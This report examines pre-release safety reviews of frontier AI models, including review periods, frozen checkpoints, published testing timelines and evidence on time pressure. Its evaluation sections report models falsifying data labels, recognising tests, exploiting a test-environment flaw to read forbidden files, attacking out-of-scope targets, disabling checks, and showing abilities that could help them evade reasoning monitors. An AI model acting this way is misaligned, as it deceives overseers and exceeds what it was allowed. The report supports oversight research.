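# Minimum review periods and frozen checkpoints in AI safety review

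## What a safety review before release involves

In a pre-release safety review, reviewers test a new AI model for dangerous abilities and for gaps in its safeguards before the developer offers it to customers. These reviews concentrate on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Reviewers try to find out, for example, whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Some are internal reviewers, who work for the developer but did not build the model. Others are contracted reviewers, outside organisations that test the model under an agreement with the developer.

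The results matter because developers have tied decisions to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that also tests models, counted twelve companies with a published policy on severe risks. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection, and nine state conditions under which the company would hold back a deployment.

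A threshold is useful only if reviewers can measure the model properly, which requires enough time and access to the same model customers will get. The developer controls both. Reviewers have often had only days, and the version they tested has sometimes differed from the one released. Proposals from 2026 would have developers guarantee a minimum review period and a frozen checkpoint. Understanding these terms requires knowing how a model is developed.

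### From training run to product

A frontier model is a network of connected processing units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year, describes how developers arrive at those numbers. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). They typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications.

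Every round changes the weights, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. Several snapshots can share one model name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on the model's capabilities, risks and tests, describes staff testing several snapshots that had been through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without that training, and the final release candidate. A helpful-only model answers any request, including a harmful one, so testing it shows what the underlying model could do if someone got past the safeguards.

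A test on one checkpoint is evidence about a later one only to the extent that the training in between did not change the behaviour being tested. A model that can plan a cyberattack in March can probably still do so in April, but it may not refuse the same requests, because late post-training tends to adjust refusals.

The weights are also only part of what a customer uses. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers usually add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. They may also add filters that block harmful requests or answers, and tools that let the model search the web or run code. Any of these can change what the product does while the weights stay the same. A model that gives poor advice about a network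 intrusion may do much better once it can run commands and see the errors.

A developer may use a model inside the company, including for its own research, before releasing it to customers. This is called internal deployment.

### The course of a review

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers' own teams typically assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the mitigations, the measures meant to contain them. Outside reviewers can support either assessment, but they usually do less of the work and start out less familiar with the model.

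Reviewers first need access to the model. Internal reviewers can test checkpoints during training, whereas contracted reviewers must wait for the developer to give them access, normally under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's default as access to models intended for the public or ready for production, with deeper access where a safety question calls for it. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints and some of its own results. Testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safety mitigations. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, which may reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, usually asks for one snapshot as close as possible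 to the configuration that will ship, including its tools and safeguards, and another without safety filters or safety training.

The next step is set-up, in which reviewers decide what to measure, choose tests, and write the code that puts questions to the model and scores the answers. In July 2026, government AI institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published a guide to this work, *Best Practice* (2026). They recommend preregistration, in which reviewers draft and approve their experiments before they connect to the model. Reviewers can therefore finish part of the set-up before the review period starts, though this is harder if they learn only once it is under way that the model has a new tool.

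Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. It takes time because reviewers have to work by trial and error. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, producing a low score that understates the model's ability. As a starting point, the International Network suggests looking closely at two to five test items, tuning prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the items, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final score. On a test of 200 questions, that would leave roughly 50 for the published score. Reviewers who tune and score on the same questions risk an inflated result. If they skip the tuning, they may miss an ability that a determined user would find.

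Reviewers then run the tests, starting with small runs to catch bugs, alternating between these and larger trials, and launching the full run once they trust the configuration. How long this takes depends heavily on the test. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* reports that Irregular, a Tel Aviv company of about 45 people, runs its tests over days or weeks. In a typical test, its staff instruct a model to carry out a cyberattack inside an isolated computer environment. Other tests need people to work with the model. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of specialists work through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice. The institutes' guide covers only tests that a computer can score and leaves out human trials, agents and attacks on safeguards, so its sequence of steps is close to the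 simplest case.

Reviewers analyze the results to check whether the scores are valid. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by searching for the answers online or disabling a check that they would have failed. They may also misread an instruction, refuse a task in a way the scoring software records as inability, or behave differently because something in the prompt looks like a test. The service may also be faulty. For example, a provider can run the same weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model weaker. The International Network advises reviewers to read transcripts for such problems, especially those of failed runs, and to rerun the affected tests if necessary. If a reviewer finds a serious problem on the last day of access, they can report it but won't have time to correct it.

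The reviewer then writes a report, which the developer normally sees before the public does. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. OpenAI reviews and approves outside publications, and says it does so for confidentiality and accuracy. Its published contract terms are broader. They require its written approval before publication and class the outputs of unreleased models, including snapshots, as confidential.

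The developer may respond with a fix, a restriction or a reasoned refusal. When OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, it spent several weeks sharing test results and methods with outside assessors. It changed its final procedure after their comments, recorded the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. Those assessors were reviewing a method. If reviewers find a fault in the model itself, the developer may need to train it further, which produces a checkpoint they have not examined.

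The last step is the release decision, which the developer makes. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, is not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A developer can also choose a limited release. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large jump in capabilities, and instead supplied it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

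### The two guarantees

A minimum review period is the shortest time guaranteed between giving reviewers a model and releasing or using it. A frozen checkpoint is one that the developer promises not to change between the start of review and release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to the auditing institute AVERI, cited in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A minimum review period is a firmer promise than "adequate" time because the developer cannot shorten it when a launch is running late.

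A minimum review period and a frozen checkpoint are each weak without the other. Suppose reviewers spend six weeks on a checkpoint, and the developer then runs another round of reinforcement learning and ships the result. Their report describes a different model from the one released. Changes to safeguards can cause a similar problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly run tests to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked.

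Suppose reviewers have the exact weights, prompt and filters that will ship, but only for one afternoon. If they find something alarming, that is good evidence however quickly they found it. Far more often they will find nothing, and after an afternoon without elicitation or repeated runs, that result is compatible with both a safe model and a dangerous one.

The wording of a time guarantee can also be misunderstood. "Ten days for review" could mean that the developer can't release before the tenth day, or that the reviewers must finish by then. A minimum review period has the first meaning, which protects the reviewers rather than the launch date. In practice, it can become a deadline for the reviewers if the developer announces a launch for the eleventh day and treats unfinished work as their problem.

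An access window is the calendar time during which a reviewer can use the model, and it may be much longer than the time spent testing. A reviewer with a three-week window could easily lose two days to account problems and a week to another client's model. Reviewers can also work outside the window, preparing tests beforehand and going through saved transcripts afterwards. SecureBio commits to disclosing its access window in its reports, along with the likely effect on its judgement if the access was insufficient, which is more informative than giving only the number of days.

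The choice between calendar and business days also matters. Ten business days are two weeks, but if access opens on a Friday evening, the next ten calendar days include only six business days, or fewer if there is a public holiday. Automated runs can continue over a weekend, while reading transcripts generally waits until people return to work, so the difference most affects the parts of a review that need judgement.

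### Effective challenge

With enough time and the right model, reviewers can do a serious review, but it may still have no effect on the model. Bank regulators have a standard that addresses this problem. Banks use quantitative models to approve loans, value assets and work out how much capital they need, and a faulty model can be expensive. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle is effective challenge, "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

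In the bank regulators' guidance, effective challenge of a model depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are stronger when they are separate from the model's development and when pay and company culture support them. Competence is the technical knowledge to analyse and criticise the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and the backing of senior managers. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), sets the standard for independence that validators, a bank's internal reviewers, generally have no stake in whether a model passes. The guidance treats criticism from a model's users sceptically, because they seldom object to errors that work in their favour. A product team waiting to launch has much the same incentive to overlook errors that favour release.

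The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text keeps effective challenge, restated as expertise, independence and the organisational standing to bring about change, but it sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states. The law firm Orrick notes that the new text drops the detailed passages on separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. So no AI company has to meet the banking standard, and the older version is more useful to borrow because it explains where each condition comes from. The analogy is limited, because a bank can compare a credit model's forecasts with the loans that later went bad, while a reviewer of a frontier model is often trying to rule out a disaster that has never happened.

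All three conditions depend on time and access, competence most clearly. An expert who has no time for elicitation may report the same low score as a beginner, and an expert given the wrong checkpoint may accurately describe a model other than the one being released.

A contracted reviewer who relies on the developer's goodwill for early access to the next model has a reason to be lenient about this one, even if, as at OpenAI, no payment depends on the findings. A short review period also discourages reviewers from starting difficult investigations that they are unlikely to finish before their access ends. Internal reviewers face a related pressure when colleagues with a launch date are waiting for their verdict.

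A finding's influence depends on when it arrives and which checkpoint it describes. If it arrives after launch, the developer has to withdraw or patch a product that people are already using. If it concerns an earlier checkpoint, the product team can reply that the problem has since been fixed, and the reviewer cannot check. A guaranteed review period with a frozen checkpoint addresses both problems. It does not give reviewers authority over the release decision, and Transformer similarly complains that companies have no obligation to act on the findings of government testing.

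## How long reviewers have had, 2023 to 2026

Developers do not report review times in a standard way. Some give the date a tester received the model, others give only a number of days, and many mention outside testing without saying how long it lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects published figures for models up to GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it but tells readers to consult the original documents for anything they need verified. The rows below that rely on this collection are therefore unverified.

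Most of the dates for autumn 2026 come from the organisations that ran or commissioned the tests, in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes a reviewer who got no access before release. The row on OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o comes from a Washington Post article reprinted in Maine's Sun Journal.

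Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its US counterpart. "Lead" is the number of days between a reviewer's first access to a model and its release. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Model and release | Reviewer | Access window | Working time | Lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
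| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began August 2022 | – | About 7 months from start of recruiting | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | – | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Early March to late June | – | About 10 weeks (inferred) | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | – | One week | – | Sun Journal |
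| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | – | 15 days | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | – | 9 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | – | Mostly one week | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days (system card); three weeks (METR) | – | miclchen |
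| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | Three weeks | 28 days | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | From 22 September | Less than a week | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | From 13 November | 8 days | 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – | miclchen |
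| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | – | 3 working days | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo | From 24 January | Less than the lead | 12 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 8 days | – | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | 2 days with fast access | – | OpenAI |
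| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | AISI | – | "Limited" | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None before release | None | None | Ticong |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | From 26 October | 18 days to final report | 22 days | SecureBio |

METR had 28 days with GPT-5, the longest lead time from o1 onwards. Among the lead times with known dates, it is the only one that covers the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most risks. Most of the others were between one and three weeks. AISI worked on Claude Opus 4.6 for three days, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

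Some recent reviews have no dates. OpenAI describes what SecureBio and Irregular found in GPT-6 Astra but does not say when either had the model. Anthropic mentions an outside partner who saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached, so that model did have outside testing, though not by AISI. Claude Fable 5 had over 1,000 hours of external red-teaming, in which people try to get past a model's safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. That total does not show how long the review lasted, since 1,000 hours could be one working week for twenty-five people or five weeks for five. The newest models from Anthropic and Google, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, are not in the table, but this is not evidence that their developers kept the review windows secret.

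### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the paper that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet a May launch date that the company's leaders had already chosen. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party.

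The protocol was part of OpenAI's preparedness programme, announced the previous October to bring more rigour to the study of catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined these as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the protocol. Where risks were high enough, it called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and for outside auditors.

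According to the Sun Journal text, the employees who complained were dismayed that the company had treated its new protocol as an afterthought. They did not expect the model to fail. Two former OpenAI employees made wider criticisms. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark supports the claim of a pattern but is not evidence about this particular week.

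OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said that the company had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, defended the week in more detail, telling the paper that it had been "squeezed" but was long enough to complete the tests. The team had seen in April that time would be tight and had agreed a fallback plan with senior managers, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the model arrived, the team rehearsed the tests and scheduled human evaluators in several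 cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews results and advises the company's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them. The staff member did not recommend repeating the exercise and said the company was rethinking its whole approach.

The critics and OpenAI agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether finishing a planned list of tests in a week amounts to a proper review. The preparation counts in OpenAI's favour, since a team that has rehearsed its tests can do far more in a week than one starting from nothing. So does the fallback plan, under which a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, though not the launch date. The warning to the advisory group also matters, because it means that the people judging the evidence were short of time, as well as those gathering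 it. None of the paper's sources said that the tests had missed a dangerous capability.

Outside red-teamers worked with successive snapshots of GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before its launch, while the preparedness team did its evaluations in one week. A company and a critic could therefore cite very different review periods for the same model, and both would be accurate.

### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

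The second press report, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), appeared on 11 April 2025. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess its models. They also described less thorough testing, with fewer resources for reducing the risks.

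Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, and they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025) and Windows Central. Some testers had less than a week with o3 before its planned release. One person then testing the full version of o3 called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI also pointed to its automated testing tools and its tests of near-final models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

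The two-month detail is the strongest evidence in the story, because a tester who left after a week would have missed whatever surfaced then. How far it applies to later models is less clear. The published accounts do not name the capabilities or explain how the testers found them, and the people examining GPT-4 in 2022 had few established methods. Someone who already has a test for a particular ability may find it in a day. The GPT-4 experience is a better guide to abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which a fixed set of automated tests is also least likely to reveal.

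Individual testers may also have had access for less than the full six months. According to miclchen, OpenAI's system card dates the start of recruitment to August 2022, about seven months before launch, but does not specify how long anyone had access.

The claim about o3 cannot have been true of every outside group, because METR had more than a week. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR described it as "only three weeks". The two figures would agree if the 15 days were working days. METR's use of "only" suggests that it still found the time short. Most likely, OpenAI gave different groups different amounts of time, and the newspaper's sources included some of those who had the least.

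### What reviewers left undone

Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, then launched the model on 5 February without a formal assessment from Apollo. The first checkpoint came twelve days before launch, but Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter, according to miclchen. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, and decided not to provide a formal assessment at that stage.

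Apollo could have published whatever partial results it had. Declining to do so avoided the risk that limited evidence would reassure customers, but it also left the public with no independent finding from Apollo on whether the model was inclined to deceive or sabotage.

Seven months later, Apollo did publish results for GPT-6 Astra, after three days of testing. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, and 50.6 per cent at the maximum, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

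Apollo collected a large sample despite having only three days. Besides the 10,000 ordinary runs, it made 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and found no false labels in them. At a rate of 17 in 10,000, a test of 100 runs has only about a 16 per cent chance of producing even one false label (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰), so automation let Apollo see a behaviour that a small test would probably have missed. But more runs of the same task cannot show whether Astra behaved well because it had recognised the test. To find out, Apollo would have needed time to design different experiments.

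AISI ran into a similar limit with the same model. It was testing whether people could still catch Astra misbehaving by monitoring its reasoning and actions. In simpler tests, Astra showed two abilities that could help a model evade monitoring. Without writing out any reasoning, it could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, against less than four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, up from 48 per cent. AISI then planned to test Astra on long tasks with tools, but could not complete those tests. As OpenAI acknowledges, AISI therefore had less clarity, when the card was published, about how Astra might get past monitors in practice.

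AISI was also still running experiments when OpenAI published the card. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra had attacked targets outside the permitted scope, such as by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and AISI had not yet established how much this affected its actions. This matters because a model that attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake is less dangerous than one that would attack a real project.

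Some caveats in evaluators' reports have causes other than limited time. METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public models it had tested, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". One plausible reason is that METR had six days with o1-preview, and another is that elicitation is difficult. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested the full o1 that December, they called their findings preliminary and partial, and noted that methods were still changing quickly. A longer review period would help more with METR's problem than with changing methods.

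In its review of GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, SecureBio had time to find a fault, report it and test the correction. It received the model on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. It had tested a version with the outer filters for biology switched off, to see what the model would refuse by itself. That version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November, and the corrected version refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release.

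The versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so an ordinary customer would probably not have got the help. The correction still mattered for cases where someone defeats the filters or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted user. Four days were enough to find the problem, but an eight-day review, like SecureBio's of GPT-5.5, would have ended on 2 November, before the corrected version arrived.

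Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that this had caused concern within the UK government. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. The decision stood out because AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations. Weeks earlier, according to Ticong, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5.

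### Has review time declined?

GPT-4's testers had months, while no reviewer in the table has had more than four weeks with a new model since o1. But GPT-4 is a single case from the start of the period, and it dominates any trend line that includes it. Comparing review periods for the same reviewer and developer over time is a fairer test, because access depends so much on the arrangement between them.

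METR's time with OpenAI's models rose through spring 2025 and had fallen by that November. It had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and about three weeks with o3 that spring. It worked on GPT-5 for three weeks and had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. SecureBio's reviews of OpenAI's models lengthened during 2026, from eight days for GPT-5.5 to eighteen for GPT-6.2 Astra.

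AISI's time with Anthropic's models points the other way. AISI had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5, three working days for Opus 4.6 and none before release for Mythos 5.1. The eight days began on 13 November 2025 and included six weekdays, so the time halved from six working days to three between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, a smaller fall than the mixed units suggest. The series leaves out Mythos 5, which AISI did test, and a decline at one institute with one developer does not show that review times fell across the industry.

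Selective disclosure makes a general trend even harder to establish. miclchen includes only models whose review duration was published or can be inferred, and warns that they may not be representative. The bias could run either way, since a developer has a reason to publicise a long review period and a reviewer has a reason to mention a short one as a caveat. OpenAI's control over outside publications may add to the bias. Its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's GPT-5 report, a condition METR had not accepted for its other published reports. Refusals are the hardest cases to count, because a reviewer who never receives a model has no test report in which to record the refusal. The Mythos 5.1 case became public because people spoke to a newspaper.

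Comparisons are also unreliable when they treat the lead, the time from first access to release, as working time. CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release, but it is unclear from the published record whether METR still had access on launch day. The table would list 28 days for GPT-5 if it gave only leads, but 22 if it gave only the time to first results, which was four days for GPT-6.2 Astra.

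OpenAI's defence has some merit, because automation lets a day of testing cover more than it did in 2023. One measured part of the automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. That would take a thousand A100s a little over eight days, and ten thousand less than one day. A developer can therefore finish this kind of testing sooner by using more chips.

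Other tests have become longer as the models have improved. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser without human guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some normal protections. They set Astra to work on the official release, which took another 12 hours. The two runs took 41 hours in total, more than half of a three-day window. Adding chips would not necessarily have shortened them, because each step depended on the one before.

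Delaying a launch does not necessarily give outside reviewers more time. OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in the year because of its cybersecurity capability (The Next Web, 2026), yet Apollo still had only three days with a near-final version.

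## What time pressure does to the quality of a review

The best indirect evidence on how time pressure affects frontier model reviews comes from drug approval, patents, auditing and software, where experts have had different amounts of time for similar work and researchers could look for what they missed. Nobody has run a controlled trial that gave some reviewers of a frontier model a week and others a month.

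### Drugs approved just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed new drugs without a time limit. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act then gave the agency fees from drug companies to pay for more staff, in exchange for deadlines. The agency had six months to review priority drugs and twelve months (ten after 1997) to review standard ones. It risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed the deadline for more than one drug in ten. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

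In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA replied that the deadlines were guidelines its managers could miss, and pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter corrected the figures in a letter to the journal but stood by the conclusion, and said the FDA's own records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new count: 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, few enough that reclassifying two or three would noticeably change the result.

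In a later, longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) first used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to check whether the deadlines had changed the timing of decisions. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four, and the approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before the deadline existed, approval had been less likely in month six than in month four or month eight. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from month twelve to month ten, the cluster of approvals moved with it.

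The team then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.92 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. They had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

FDA officials disputed this study too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that it contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, and that with clean data the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors...*, examined more than 200 drugs submitted after November 1997. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, 11 of these were later taken off the market for safety reasons and 30 had new boxed warnings, and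 closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome. With so few withdrawals, a study can easily miss a real effect or produce a ratio as large as 6.92 partly by chance.

A separate team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, found the association again in a 2017 JAMA study that used a broader measure of harm. They followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of 11.7 years and counted 123 safety events, mostly boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. The rate was significantly higher for drugs approved near the deadline (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

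All of these comparisons have the same weakness. A drug with worrying trial results is more likely to cause problems later, even if nobody hurried, and it also takes longer to review, which makes a decision close to the deadline more likely. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and its novelty, but they could not adjust for how uneasy the reviewers were, because no database records it.

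*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of this problem by studying dates unrelated to any particular drug. Across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made 18.64 per cent of their approvals in December, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs in both American and European data, though with full controls the American estimate was only marginally significant.

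Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. The extra harm also did not come from companies timing risky applications to land in a busy month, because drugs whose reviews were due in December had no more adverse effects than the rest. The excess was larger in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until December, as one would expect if haste were the cause. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports an FDA spokesperson's response that almost 40 per cent of approvals fell in December before the 1992 act and that approvals had since spread out. This suggests that the American surge has shrunk, but it does not explain why drugs approved in December had more adverse effects.

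Deadlines clearly affect when the FDA approves drugs. They probably also make some approvals less safe, given the December results, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the larger ratios deserve little weight.

### Patent examiners after a promotion

Patent examiners search for similar earlier inventions to help decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. In the United States they spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman, two law professors who used the patent office's pay scale to study the effect of time. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner may spend on an application by 10 to 15 per cent, and examiners at the top grade get about half as much time as those at the bottom.

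Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of these promotions. After a promotion, the same person scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which is evidence against the other possible explanation, that senior examiners had stopped rejecting good applications.

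Experience could also explain why examiners grant more patents after a promotion. Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014) notes that Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already shown that more experienced examiners grant more patents. But experience builds gradually, whereas the allotted hours drop at each promotion, so following one examiner across several promotions helps to separate the two. It cannot rule out the effects of other changes that a promotion may bring, such as greater confidence or lighter supervision.

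A different objection concerns the professors' interpretation of their results. When they briefed congressional staff on a proposal to give examiners more time, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) included the complaint that a harmful "bad patents" premise had infected the whole paper, while calling its conclusions about time "seemingly innocuous". This dispute is about whether the United States grants too many patents, and an opponent of stricter examination could still accept that examiners with less time search less.

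### Auditors and software reviewers

In a review of the research, Pietsch and Messier (2017) distinguish two kinds of time pressure on auditors. A time budget limits the hours an audit may use, and a deadline sets the date it must end by. Pietsch and Messier cite a suggestion that deadlines may threaten quality more than budgets do. Reviewers of AI models face both, since a team with a month of access may still have only enough staff for a week of work.

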